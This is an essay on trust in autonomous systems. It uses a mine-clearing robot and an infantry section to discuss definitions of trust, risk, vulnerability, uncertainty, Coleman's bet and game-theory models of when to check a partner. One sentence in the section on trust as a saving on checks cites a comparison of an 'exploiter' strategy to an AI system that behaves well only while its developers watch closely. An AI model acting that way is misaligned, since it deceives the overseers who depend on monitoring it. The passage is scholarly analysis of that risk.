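# Trust in autonomous systems: risk, vulnerability and interdependence

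## What trust means when people depend on machines

Trust in autonomous systems is a field of research on people who entrust their safety or work to machines that choose their own actions. Psychologists, sociologists and management scholars originally developed most of its terms to describe trust between people. Armed forces have a particular interest in the subject because a soldier who acts on a machine's mistake may die.

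Suppose an infantry section of about eight soldiers must use a road before dark, and the enemy may have mined it. A robot has searched the road and reported it clear. None of the soldiers watched the search, and without detectors they cannot repeat it. They can walk up the road or refuse. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review of British policy, lists clearing explosive devices from routes among the uses that armed forces have in mind for such machines.

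### Trustor, trustee and task

Writers on trust usually describe it in the form "A trusts B to do X." A is the trustor, the person or group that trusts, here the section. B is the trustee, here the robot. X is what A counts on B to do, here to find any mine in this road.

People often say they trust someone or something without saying what they trust it to do, and then they talk past each other. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) describes a specialist whom colleagues trust with technical analysis but might not trust to approach an important customer. Likewise, a robot might find metal mines in dry gravel but miss plastic ones in mud, and soldiers who knew this could trust it on one road and not on the next. The philosopher Lars Hertzberg would leave the task out altogether. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti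 and colleagues, 2025) quotes his view that whoever trusts a person trusts *him*, with no list of respects in which one distrusts him. That may be right about an old friend, but it fits the robot badly, since no sensible soldier would trust it to judge who is an enemy just because it searches well.

Claims about trust also need to specify who or what is being trusted. Soldiers who say they trust the robot may mean that they trust the engineer who started it, or the officer who declared the road open. Krause notes that trust in a system depends partly on how much people trust its inventor, its owner and the organisation that issues it.

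Trustworthiness is the qualities in the trustee that make trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. For example, soldiers may leave an excellent robot in the back of a truck because they think it works badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a trustworthy person must clearly be competent and committed to the task, but philosophers dispute whether the person must also have the right motive, such as care for the trustor. Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do the trustor good, aside from any profit motive. Integrity is the trustee's adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable.

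Ability is easy to apply to a robot, but benevolence hardly fits, because a mine-searching machine has no evident wish to get the soldiers home safely. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by the engineers Lee and See, instead uses performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Under this scheme, any goodwill is the designers' rather than the machine's.

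Two soldiers with the same facts may still disagree about whether to trust the robot. Mayer and colleagues attribute part of such differences to propensity to trust, a stable readiness to trust others in general, which shapes a person's trust before they know anything about the particular trustee. This propensity would matter a good deal among soldiers who first saw the robot that afternoon.

### Automatic and autonomous machines

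An automatic machine carries out steps that someone fixed beforehand. An automatic mine-searcher might drive in straight lines at a set speed and stop whenever its detector passed a set reading. An autonomous system selects its own actions in changing conditions without a person directing each one. Krause reports the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which describes a system that can understand "high-level intent and direction", perceive its surroundings, and choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though a human may still be watching. If a soldier tells such a robot to clear the road as far as the bridge, the robot decides which verge to search first, where to slow down, and whether to check a faint signal again.

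The border between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Lee and See count as automation any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which includes most of what the Ministry calls autonomous. Krause treats autonomy as a matter of degree that varies with at least three things: the relation of command between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people hand over, and how sophisticated and reliable the machine is. So the same robot can be more autonomous when it is out of radio contact and confirms signals itself than when an operator watches its camera and confirms each one.

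Autonomy makes a machine harder to predict because its user knows its goal but not the path it will take. A soldier who knew the straight-line searcher's pattern could mark on a map the ground it had covered. To do the same for the autonomous searcher, the soldier would also have to know what it encountered on the way and how it weighed each encounter. Many such systems also run on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, and Krause points out that even the designers may be unable to explain why such a system reached a given decision. This opacity is separate from autonomy, although the two often occur together. A robot could follow a fixed route and still judge each signal with a learned program that nobody can read, while a robot that planned its own route by written rules might leave a record that an engineer could follow.

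Lee and See argue that trust guides people's use of a machine when it is too complex to understand completely and when the situation calls for adaptive behaviour that no procedure can specify. The freedom to adapt makes a robot useful on an unknown road, but it also prevents the people who depend on it from working out in advance what it will do there.

### Three definitions

Most later work draws on three definitions. Mayer and colleagues define trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor is willing because it expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. On the road, the section trusts the robot if its soldiers are willing to walk where a missed mine would be because they expect that the robot missed none.

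In *Not So Different After All*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) looked for what accounts of trust from different disciplines had in common. They defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" about what another party intends or does. According to the reading notes *what is trust* (2011), they added that trust is not a behaviour, such as cooperating, or a choice, such as taking a risk, though it can cause such actions or result from them.

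Lee and See, writing with machines in mind, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and vulnerability.

All three combine a favourable expectation about another party with openness to harm. Predictability alone is not enough for any of them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict what he will do, so nobody brings him any. A robot that missed every plastic mine would also be predictable, but that would be no reason to trust it. All three also distinguish trust from the act that may follow from it, such as stepping onto the road. Lee and See call that act reliance.

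The first two definitions are similar. A willingness to be vulnerable is hard to distinguish from an intention to accept vulnerability, and the phrase "psychological state" mainly excludes behaviour. Lee and See's definition differs more. They use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour when circumstances allow. They define trust as an attitude, which comes one step before willingness and intention in this model.

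Suppose a corporal has watched the robot find all forty practice mines. She believes that it detects well, feels easy about having it go ahead of her, intends to follow it up the road, and then does. Now suppose instead that her officer closes the road for a reason unrelated to the robot. Lee and See can say that her trust is unchanged and only her intention has changed. If trust is the intention, an unrelated order has lowered her trust in the robot, which seems wrong. Mayer and colleagues could reply that she is still willing, in the sense that she would go if she were allowed to. The reply works, but it makes willingness look much more like an attitude. Lee and See also have a practical reason for treating trust as an attitude. A researcher who infers trust from what operators intend or do may be measuring their workload, their grasp of the situation or their confidence in their own skill.

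The definitions also differ over who or what can be a trustee, which matters more for a robot. Mayer and colleagues limit theirs to another identifiable party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". Under this definition, whether a soldier can trust the robot depends on whether he sees it as having a will of its own or as a detector on tracks. Rousseau and colleagues' definition is looser because it refers to intentions *or* behaviour, and a robot certainly has behaviour. Lee and See explicitly include machines, since their agent may be a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on someone's behalf.

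Wacquez and colleagues report that researchers on human-robot interaction still use the first and last of these definitions and have reached no consensus. Some favour the one from management research because it does not require the trustee to trust in return, which robots cannot currently do. Wacquez and colleagues, arguing from sociology, reply that trust between people is a mutual commitment and that a one-way version may be a different thing with the same name. This is a fair reason to be cautious about applying findings about colleagues directly to robots. The section still has to make its decision, whether or not the soldiers' state of mind is called trust.

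### From a laboratory game to defence research

Deutsch (1958), in *Trust and suspicion*, studied trust by experiment, which as far as he knew nobody had done before. He had checked the indexes of six or more leading social psychology textbooks and found the word in none of them. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time. In the usual story, two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year; if both confess, each serves six; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A suspect who stays silent risks ten years if the other confesses, so silence can stand for trust.

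Deutsch told one group of players to care about the other's welfare as much as their own, a second to care only about their own, and a third to try to come out ahead of the other. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa report in *Trust* that 89 per cent of the first group trusted one another, against 12.5 per cent of the third. They also object that Deutsch gave the instructions orally and reported no check on whether the players adopted them. A deeper difficulty is that players who want the fewest years in prison for the pair should stay silent whatever they expect of the other, since silence brings the total to two years instead of ten if the other is silent, and to ten instead of twelve if the other confesses. Many of the 89 per cent may therefore have acted out of good will, without needing to trust the other player.

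Mayer and colleagues later made the same distinction in general terms. They observed that an employee may cooperate with a colleague he does not trust when he expects a powerful manager to punish that colleague for any foul play. They kept Deutsch's point that trust needs something at stake, and applied it to firms where self-directed teams were replacing close supervision. They argued that trust has to replace supervision once managers can no longer watch the work directly. The soldiers who did not see the search are in much the same position as those managers.

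Engineering research had applied the idea to machines somewhat earlier. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer, argued in 1975 that trust shapes how people deal with automation much as it shapes how they deal with each other, and Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray followed with laboratory studies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Accidents gave the work some urgency. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. Their review connected this engineering work to the research on trust in firms, families and friendships.

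Defence laboratories were interested in trust in automation by 1998, when *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, laid the groundwork for a scale to measure it. Canada's defence department commissioned reviews of trust in teams and in automated systems between 2001 and 2003. Defence scientists from the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain then covered both subjects in one book, *Trust in Military Teams*, which treats soldiers and machines as members of a single working community.

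### Four conditions

The Canadian work produced the list of conditions that organises much of the later argument. Adams (2005), in *Trust vs. Confidence*, repeats a definition that she and Robert Webb wrote two years earlier, which says that questions of trust arise where there is risk, vulnerability, uncertainty and interdependence. The definition refers to trust in "another person", but Adams accepts trust in automation where the judgement rests on more than probabilities. She credits the four conditions to Mayer and colleagues, although their own definition names only vulnerability. Rousseau and colleagues named risk and interdependence, and Lee and See named uncertainty and vulnerability, so the three definitions together cover all four conditions. Whether trust needs all four is disputed.

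- Risk is the possibility of loss: there may be a mine in the road, and it may kill someone.
- Vulnerability is being open to harm through what the trustee does or fails to do: if the robot missed the mine, the soldiers pay for it.
- Uncertainty is not knowing how the trustee will act or how things will turn out: the section cannot tell a clear road from a badly searched one.
- Interdependence is a relation in which each party's results or performance turn on what the other does: the soldiers need the search, and the robot searches well only if they send it to the right stretch of road and keep it in repair.

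## Risk and vulnerability: what the trustor has at stake

Adams states the Canadian claim in a strong and a weak form. She writes that trust is "only an issue in the presence of risk, uncertainty, vulnerability" and interdependence, and then that without these conditions it "is not likely to come into play". A single case of trust with nothing at stake would refute the strong form but would be only slight evidence against the weak one. The strong form would be more useful if true, because researchers could use it to identify experiments that cannot be about trust.

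The four conditions describe the situation, but Adams and Webb's definition also lists four qualities of the trustee (competence, benevolence, integrity and predictability). Another report from the same programme, *Trust Scale Validation*, treats these qualities as the dimensions of trust in a team. A situation can meet all four conditions when the trustee has none of the qualities, in which case trust is relevant but unwarranted.

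Adams supports the claim mainly by citing Mayer and colleagues and giving an example. The reasoning behind it seems to be this:

1. To ask whether to trust another party is to ask whether to leave something one values to what that party does.
2. The question has no point if one has nothing to lose, if the other party could not bring the loss about, if one already knows what it will do and how things will turn out, or if one's results do not turn on it.
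3. So a question of trust arises only where there is risk, vulnerability, uncertainty and interdependence.

Most of the weight falls on step 2, and the mine search offers a way to test each part of it.

### Taking the conditions away one at a time

Trust, unlike prediction, requires the trustor to have something at stake. A soldier can predict that a robot will find every inert disc on a training lane, but if nobody minds a missed disc, she loses nothing she cares about by being wrong. Similarly, in Adams's example, someone who estimates from a person's record whether they will reach a meeting on time loses nothing if the estimate is wrong, while someone waiting for a friend could lose her afternoon. Adams counts only the second judgement as trust.

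A corporal who has watched the robot find forty practice mines still seems to trust it while she is at home on leave, at least if trust is an attitude, as Lee and See hold. The claim must therefore be about when a person has occasion to use her trust, and Adams's phrase "an issue" allows that reading.

The soldiers can be at risk without being vulnerable to the robot. Suppose they walk a different road that the enemy has never reached and so cannot have mined, but that is within range of enemy mortars. They may well die on it, but nothing the robot does can make that more or less likely, so the question of trusting it does not come up. On the original road, risk and vulnerability coincide if mines are the only danger and nobody else has searched, because the soldiers can then come to harm only through a mine that the robot missed. Adding mortars to that road would increase the risk without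 changing the soldiers' vulnerability to the robot.

Anyone who is vulnerable to a trustee is also at risk, because being open to harm includes the possibility of loss, though a person can be at risk without being vulnerable to a particular trustee. Risk is therefore not really a separate item on the list.

Suppose that engineers have since dug up the whole road to lay a drain and found no mine. The soldiers are no longer uncertain, so they do not need to rely on the robot's report. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, similarly hold that trust is "almost irrelevant" if a machine performs with perfect reliability. That is true only if people know the machine is perfect. On a flawless robot's first day, people do not yet know that it is flawless, so they have to decide whether to trust it just as they would with a poor one.

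In the final case, the soldiers have their own detectors and enough daylight to search the road themselves, so the robot's report becomes a second opinion. The defence contractor QinetiQ, summarising research on teams, reports that trust matters "a lot less" where members can do the job without one another, and the review *Trust in Work Teams* calls trust especially relevant where interdependence is high. Both treat this as a matter of degree, which fits this example. If a search by hand takes four hours and only two hours of daylight remain, the soldiers can check half the road and must rely on the robot's report for the rest.

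However, this test removes only the soldiers' dependence on the robot, not any dependence of the robot on them. Suppose an allied unit's robot searched the road yesterday and has since left the country. The soldiers did nothing for it and never will, but they still have to decide whether to trust its search. One-sided dependence is therefore enough to raise the question of trust, though mutual dependence may add something. Adams's list could be shortened to vulnerability and uncertainty, because vulnerability already implies risk and dependence.

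### Willingness comes before exposure

Mayer and colleagues hold that a person who is willing to be vulnerable takes on risk only when she acts on that willingness. A corporal who sits in the truck, ready to follow the robot's route, is as safe as the private beside her who has decided to refuse. The corporal takes a risk when she climbs down and starts walking, which Mayer and colleagues call risk taking in the relationship.

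Trust can still require risk, even though the corporal trusts the robot before she is in danger, if the relevant risk is the one she would face by walking. She is willing to be vulnerable to a missed mine, which she could not be if she thought the walk carried no danger. How much risk she will accept for a given amount of trust is a separate question, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a comparison between the two.

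Researchers who define trust by the choices people make would say that the corporal trusts the robot only once she is on the road. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, distinguish this behavioural tradition from a psychological one, in which they place Mayer and colleagues, and note that the two may be impossible to tell apart in observable behaviour. Actions are easier to record than willingness, but a soldier who walks up the road only because he fears his sergeant takes the same steps as the corporal.

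### What gets lost when risk replaces vulnerability

Greenberg and Marble argue that the terms "risk" and "vulnerability" change meaning when researchers apply them to machines instead of people. They searched a collection of papers on people who work with machines and found that the word "vulnerability" appears in definitions and isolated statements but is mostly absent elsewhere. They suggest that engineers prefer risk and uncertainty because they can express both as probabilities, while vulnerability seems vague and emotional. *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation* (Hannibal, 2022) quotes an example from 2018, when the roboticist Alan Wagner and his colleagues adopted Mayer's definition of trust but replaced vulnerability with risk, because they considered risk defined precisely enough to program into a robot.

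Greenberg and Marble argue that the substitution leaves out the person who gets hurt. A two per cent chance of missing a mine is the same figure whether eight soldiers or an empty truck follows the robot. A measure of risk that also counts likely casualties would capture this difference, but it does not identify whose conduct the soldiers are exposed to, and it tends to cover only the harms that someone thought to list. Greenberg and Marble point out that a machine can also harm people by doing its task in an unexpected way. A robot that found every mine and blew each one up without warning would have a perfect detection rate but might injure the soldiers behind it.

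They also propose replacing "trust" in a sentence with words about vulnerability and checking whether the meaning stays the same. "I trust the machine to fold my laundry" might mean that the speaker is willing to be vulnerable to a poor result, or only that she believes the machine will succeed. The second reading is surely more natural. A soldier who says "I trust the robot" before walking up the road probably means both things. An engineer who says it in the workshop may mean only that it will work, so a survey that asked the soldier and the engineer the same question would be combining answers that mean different things.

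Control is a related source of confusion. Greenberg and Marble call it the main way people reduce their vulnerability to another party, and they hold that more control over a machine "squarely eliminates the opportunity for trust". They criticise a review of research on trust in AI by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley, which opens with Mayer's definition and then reports an experiment by Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle in which people expressed more trust in a robot that they had controlled. Mayer's definition applies whether or not the trustor can control the other party, so Greenberg and Marble ask what the experiment measured.

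Ullman and Malle's study may well have measured how well people expected the robot to perform. But Mayer's definition allows for trust in something people partly control, and the study's participants also expressed more trust in future robots, so handling one may have made them more comfortable with robots. Control also usually leaves some risks in place. An operator with a stop button can keep a mine-detecting robot out of a ditch, so she is no longer vulnerable to its driving, but she is just as vulnerable as before if its detector misses a mine.

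### Hannibal's argument and experiments

Hannibal, a philosopher who works on human-robot interaction, argues that vulnerability is a precondition of trust and that her field has neglected it. She illustrates the idea with *Rest Energy* (1980), a performance in which the artists Marina Abramović and Ulay keep each other balanced by pulling on a drawn bow, with the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart. Neither knows whether she will be harmed, and any slip by Ulay would put her in danger. Hannibal also draws on the sociologist Barbara Misztal's argument that a person who was not vulnerable at all could meet every need without help and so would have no reason to trust anyone. Hannibal concludes that designers who try to remove all vulnerability from people's dealings with robots would also remove the need for the trust they hope to build.

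Hannibal's definition covers cases where A may come to harm if B does not do something, and A is uncertain whether B can and will do it. In such cases, A trusts B to do it if and only if A voluntarily accepts that vulnerability. The "only if" half makes accepting vulnerability a precondition of trust, which agrees with the case of the mortar road. The "if" half seems wrong. A soldier might think the robot useless and walk up the road anyway, because he would rather face mines than be caught in the open after dark. He accepts his vulnerability to a missed mine, but he does not trust the robot, because he has no favourable expectation of it. Hannibal's definition lacks that expectation, which Mayer, Rousseau, Lee and See all include.

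Hannibal and her colleagues also ran two online studies. In the first, 98 people worked through a simulated shopping trip with pictures of Pepper, a humanoid robot that helped them choose clothes. Each person saw the robot let the customer down in one of three ways: it left a promised discount out of the price, suggested changing the gender on the customer's account because of the clothes they had picked, or asked for irrelevant personal information. Participants then rated their trust on several scales from 0 to 7 and said whether they had felt vulnerable at any time. Those who had not felt vulnerable rated the robot as more reliable and more ethical. The two groups' ratings of its sincerity and capability did not differ significantly.

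The second study used video and only the version about the customer's gender. It had 32 participants, 11 of whom were also interviewed. This time the question defined feeling vulnerable as feeling uncomfortable or having any negative emotion, and 17 participants said they felt vulnerable. They rated the robot's reliability 2.58 on average, compared with 4.46 among those who said they did not. The average ratings for ethics were 2.72 and 5.21, though only 14 people gave one.

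Hannibal concludes from the first study that trust and vulnerability are measurably related even in ordinary shopping, but the relation she measured differs from the one she argued for. If vulnerability is a precondition of trust, people who are not vulnerable should have no occasion to trust, yet those who reported no vulnerability reported more trust than the rest. This does not refute her, because the question picked out people whom the robot had upset, and they unsurprisingly trusted it less afterwards. Feeling bad after the robot has acted differs from being open to harm before it acts. A test of the precondition would have to vary what people stood to lose beforehand and include a group whom the robot did not let down. The follow-up also found that feeling vulnerable was only slightly related to whether people would deal with the robot again, which is closer to what Mayer means by trust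 than a rating of the robot's honesty is.

### Small stakes and unnoticed danger

People often seem to trust when they have very little to lose, such as when they trust a stranger to give them the right time or a friend to choose a decent film. But Hannibal's studies suggest that even a small loss can make people feel vulnerable, since some participants reported feeling this way over a missing discount on clothes they were not really buying. Small losses also fit Adams's claim, which does not specify a minimum.

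This reply can make the claim impossible to refute. If disappointment is a harm in itself, as Greenberg and Marble hold, then anyone who expects anything has something to lose, namely the comfort of having been right. Even the soldier watching the robot hunt for inert discs would be vulnerable. For the condition to exclude anyone, the loss has to be something other than disappointment at a wrong prediction. The friend's bad film still meets the condition, because the trustor loses an evening.

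Greenberg and Marble doubt that small stakes make people feel truly vulnerable in the laboratory. In a well-known investment game, players are given money and may lose it by entrusting it to a partner. Greenberg and Marble argue that most people don't mind losing money they were given. They instead built a virtual-reality game in which a person and a robot must cooperate to escape a series of rooms, and the robot can either save the player from a fall or let the player drop. Their concern is reasonable if the aim is to study how soldiers feel on a mined road. But it does not show that players in the investment game didn't trust their partners, since the money belonged to the players and they could still lose it.

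Another objection is that people trust without noticing any danger. After following the robot safely along forty roads, the soldiers might talk about dinner as they walk. Hannibal follows Guido Möllering, who studies trust in organisations, in holding that people mostly take trust for granted and notice it only when something goes wrong. She therefore did not measure trust before the robot's mistake, since the question itself might have made people doubt. But her own definition of trust involves voluntarily accepting vulnerability, and it is hard to see how someone could accept a vulnerability they haven't noticed. Adams faces the same difficulty, since she agrees with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that people who trust both recognise and accept that they are at risk.

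Recognising a risk probably does not require thinking about it at the time. If someone asked the soldiers what would happen if the robot had missed a mine, they would immediately say that it could kill them. They know the danger as people know their own address, and they accepted it on an earlier road. Someone who had no idea that the road might hold mines could not give that answer, and it would be odd to say that he trusted the robot to have found them.

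### The failed sensor

Suppose, lastly, that the robot's sensor failed at the start of the search but the robot still reported the road clear. A soldier who does not know this sets out, believing that a missed mine is possible but unlikely. In fact, the robot would have missed every mine. The soldier clearly trusts the robot, and his trust is badly misplaced. He knows he is vulnerable to it but underestimates how much.

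Perceived vulnerability can also exist without actual vulnerability, and vice versa. Suppose engineers dug up the road last night and found nothing, but nobody has told the soldiers. The robot's failure can no longer hurt them, but they still go through the same doubts and decide to trust it. A player in Greenberg and Marble's game is in a similar position, because the pit is only an image but the sensation of falling is real. In the reverse case, a soldier from another unit walks up the road without knowing that anyone suspected mines or that a robot had searched for them. He is as exposed to the failed sensor as anybody, but he does not trust the robot, because he has never heard of it.

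So trust requires the trustor to believe he is vulnerable, even if he isn't thinking about it at the time. His actual vulnerability determines how much harm the mistake will do him. Hannibal would object to this distinction. Following the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, she holds that vulnerability arises as people engage with the world, and is neither an external fact nor a creation of the mind. This view has some merit, since a robot with a failed sensor endangers nobody while it sits in a shed. But the soldier on the road is mistaken about his own exposure, and explaining his mistake requires referring to the state of the sensor, which is the same whatever he feels. Asking him how vulnerable he feels, as Hannibal asked her shoppers, may help explain why he set out, but it will not show how much danger he is in.

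## Uncertainty: what trust does when the outcome cannot be known

A soldier who tried to prepare for every mistake the robot might have made would never set out. The robot may have missed a plastic mine under the left verge, skipped the culvert, or reported the road clear before it reached the bridge. She could always think of more possibilities, and each calls for a different precaution.

Niklas Luhmann based his account of trust on the problem of uncertainty. In *Trust and Power*, a new edition of two books from 1968 and 1975, Luhmann (2017) argues that the future holds far more possibilities than can ever come about, and that people who had to deal with all of them could not decide anything. He calls this excess of possibilities complexity. Trust reduces it by letting people "prune the future" until they can act.

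According to *Trust on the Line* (Keymolen, 2016), complexity has two sources in Luhmann's theory. Other people can act in ways nobody foresaw, and only one of many possible futures will become real. Luhmann's answer to both is trust, which means "to behave as though the future were certain". A soldier who trusts the robot knows it could have missed a mine, but she no longer chooses her steps to avoid one.

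Esposito (2024), in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, uses Luhmann's theory to describe trust as controlled indifference. The trustor does not need to know the details of what the other party does, but she monitors her trust and can withdraw it. She also recognises that she may regret trusting. Esposito thinks this distinguishes trust from hope, which is only a wish that things will turn out well.

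Distrust, like trust, simplifies the world. A soldier who has decided not to trust the robot can ignore all its reports and walk only on ground she has checked with her own detector. This gives her less to think about but leaves her fewer roads to use. Esposito argues that people who trust can keep more options open because they can act on matters they have not examined themselves.

### Three meanings of "reducing uncertainty"

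Writers often say that trust reduces uncertainty, which can mean three things. A soldier using a mine-detecting robot may learn more about it, for example by watching it search a lane of practice mines. She may consider fewer possibilities, for example by no longer planning for a missed mine. Or someone may make the robot less likely to fail, for example by fitting a better detector.

Trust alone changes what people prepare for without changing what they know or the risk they face. Suppose two soldiers stand behind the same mine-clearing robot and have read the same test results, but only one of them trusts it. They have the same knowledge, and the chance that a mine remains in the road is the same for both. The soldier who distrusts the robot wants wide gaps between the men and a stretcher party at the near end of the road, while the other is thinking about what they will do at the bridge.

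Trust can indirectly reveal the outcome or make a good one more likely. If the soldier trusts the robot enough to walk the road, she will find out whether it was safe. Between people, trust may even improve the trustee's conduct. Kretschmer, in *Trust and Corruption*, draws on Morton Deutsch's finding that people who trust also tend to be trustworthy, and infers that two slightly trusting people who meet by chance can build up each other's trust. A sentry may watch more carefully because he knows that the others are asleep. But the soldiers' trust cannot improve the robot's search, which ended hours ago.

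Confusing these meanings is dangerous because people feel much the same relief when they have less to think about as when they know more. Soldiers who have stopped worrying about mines may conclude that the road has become safer.

### Coleman's bet

The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet. His *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* describes a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros who took a call one Friday afternoon from a Norwegian shipowner. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release the man's ship without £200,000 in cash. Within minutes the manager had arranged the payment, with no contract and only the shipowner's word to rely on. He knew exactly what the bank could lose and roughly what it could gain in future business, but he knew least about the chance that the shipowner would repay.

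Coleman thinks that a trustor needs only these three quantities. Let p be the chance that the trustee performs, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not. Someone who places trust gains pG on average and loses (1−p)L on average, so placing trust pays when pG is greater than (1−p)L. Dividing both sides by (1−p)G gives Coleman's inequality:

p/(1−p) > L/G

Solving for p gives a threshold of L/(L+G). If the manager valued the future business at £2,000, for instance, the possible loss was a hundred times the possible gain, and he needed to be just over 99 per cent sure of the shipowner.

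For the mine search, let p be the chance that the robot's report is right and no mine remains where the section will walk. Suppose, for illustration, that getting up the road before dark scores 1, walking onto a missed mine scores −99, and refusing to walk scores 0. The threshold is then 99/(99+1), or 0.99. At p = 0.98 the section loses 1 point on average by walking, and at p = 0.995 it gains half a point.

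These numbers put a soldier's death on the same scale as a convenient arrival, which many people would refuse to do. Under the inequality, if the loss is 9,999 times the gain, the soldiers need a p above 0.9999, and someone who thinks no gain could compensate for a death should never walk up a road that might be mined. Coleman also assumes that the trustor neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, so a cautious soldier would want a higher p than the formula gives.

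The three quantities are the trustor's own estimates, and other people can influence them. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make the drawbacks of signing up friends and family look like benefits. The recruit's decision is then rational by Coleman's standard, even though the scheme hasn't changed. An officer who dwells on the dangers of spending the night in the open similarly influences the trustor's estimate of G.

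### What a check is worth

The section may have a third option besides walking and refusing. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that engineers could check the road with a method that finds every mine and harms nobody, and that the delay would subtract 0.3 on the same scale. If the road is clear, the section walks and gains 1, minus the 0.3. If it is not, the section stays put and loses only the 0.3. The average result of checking first is therefore pG − c, where c is the loss from the delay.

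| Chance p that the road is clear | Walk unchecked | Check first | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −1.0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.695 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.699 | 0 |

Checking is better than unchecked trust when c is less than (1−p)L, the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose c = 0.3. At p = 0.995 the average loss is 0.495, so the check is worth making. At p = 0.999 it is only 0.099, and the section does better to walk without checking. The two options are equal when p is about 0.997, so being able to check raises the threshold for unchecked trust from 0.99 to that value, even though the robot is no less reliable than before.

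A check is most useful when p is at the threshold of 0.99. Above the threshold, the section would walk without a check, so the check only helps by preventing a mistake, which becomes less likely as p rises. Below it, the section would refuse without a check, so the check only helps by showing that the road is clear, which becomes less likely as p falls. This fits Coleman's remark that trustors look for information to move their estimate of p well away from the point where they could decide either way.

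Real checks are worse than this one. If the engineers found only half of the mines the robot missed, their check would prevent an average loss of about 0.25 at p = 0.995, and would no longer be worth 0.3. Sweeping a mined road also puts the engineers in danger.

### Trust as a saving on checks

Some researchers define trust by this saving. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a population of 100 players who meet in pairs, play the Prisoner's Dilemma about fifty times in a row, and tend to copy whoever scores better. One well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate first and then repeat the other player's last move. A player who uses it has to check what that move was, and loses 0.25 points a round for doing so, compared with the 1 point each player earns when both cooperate.

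Players who use the trusting strategy also start by checking every round. Once their partner has cooperated three more times than he has defected, they cooperate every round and check only one in four on average. If a check reveals a defection, they go back to tit-for-tat for good. Over fifty rounds with a partner who always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player spends 12.5 points on checks and a trusting player about 3.7.

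The trusting strategy was the most common one as long as each check deducted no more than about 0.3 points from the player's score. When checks deducted much more than that, players who always defect took over. Han and colleagues also included exploiters, who cooperate until the other player stops checking every round and defect from then on. Against a trusting player who checks one round in four, their defection goes undetected for four rounds on average. If trusting players check much less often than that, exploiters can become the most common type. If trusting players check much more often, they lose most of the points they save by skipping checks. Unless checks deduct no points, the best rate lies in between.

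The robot gains nothing by making soldiers feel safer than they are. But a detector that works on forty roads and then wears out produces the same record as an exploiter, so the soldiers have the same reason to keep checking occasionally. Perret, Powers and Han have since compared the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well only while its developers are watching closely.

Another of their results applies less well to the robot. When pairs played only about twenty rounds and Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, the trusting strategy almost disappeared, because a single betrayal earned more than the remaining rounds could make up for. That result depends on players cheating when they gain from it, but a mine-searching robot does not search worse when more lives depend on it. Higher stakes still justify more checking because, as in the worked example, a larger L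 makes each prevented mistake worth more.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to games in which defecting is less tempting and to players who sometimes defect by accident. The trusting strategy was common in all the games. It increased cooperation in every game when players sometimes defected by accident, but mainly in the high-temptation games when they did not. Two tit-for-tat players notice every accidental defection and start a cycle of retaliation, whereas a trusting player does not see most of them. This advantage applies only to relationships in which the other side retaliates. Soldiers gain no such advantage from overlooking a robot's mistake, because the robot would not retaliate, and the mistake may kill them.

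Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how often people decline to pay for a check, which an observer can count without access to anyone's state of mind. But the count also depends on the price of a check. In the worked example, at p = 0.995, the section should pay for a check at a price of 0.3 but walk unchecked if the price rises to 0.6. An observer who counted checks would report that the soldiers now trusted the robot more, when only the price had changed. The measure works if an experimenter keeps the price and the stakes fixed, which is harder on operations than in a laboratory.

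Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, reaches a similar view from promise theory, which describes people and machines as agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. He divides trust into an assessment of how well an agent keeps its promises and a rate of checking on it, which should rise as the assessment worsens. In his formula, a party that receives a promise compares its own effort in accepting it with the effort it judges the other agent to be making. The gap between the two equals ½ρv² plus the risk the receiving party accepts, where v is its rate of checking and ρ measures how involved it is. For the same gap and ρ, a party that accepts three-quarters of the gap as risk can therefore check half as often as one that accepts no risk.

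Burgess borrows the form of this formula from the physics of energy and says that its units are arbitrary, so the section cannot use it to calculate how many metres of road to search again. Its most useful feature is that it counts the accepted risk as part of the budget. Soldiers who check less still face the remaining danger and ought to know how much of it they have accepted.

### Is calculation trust at all?

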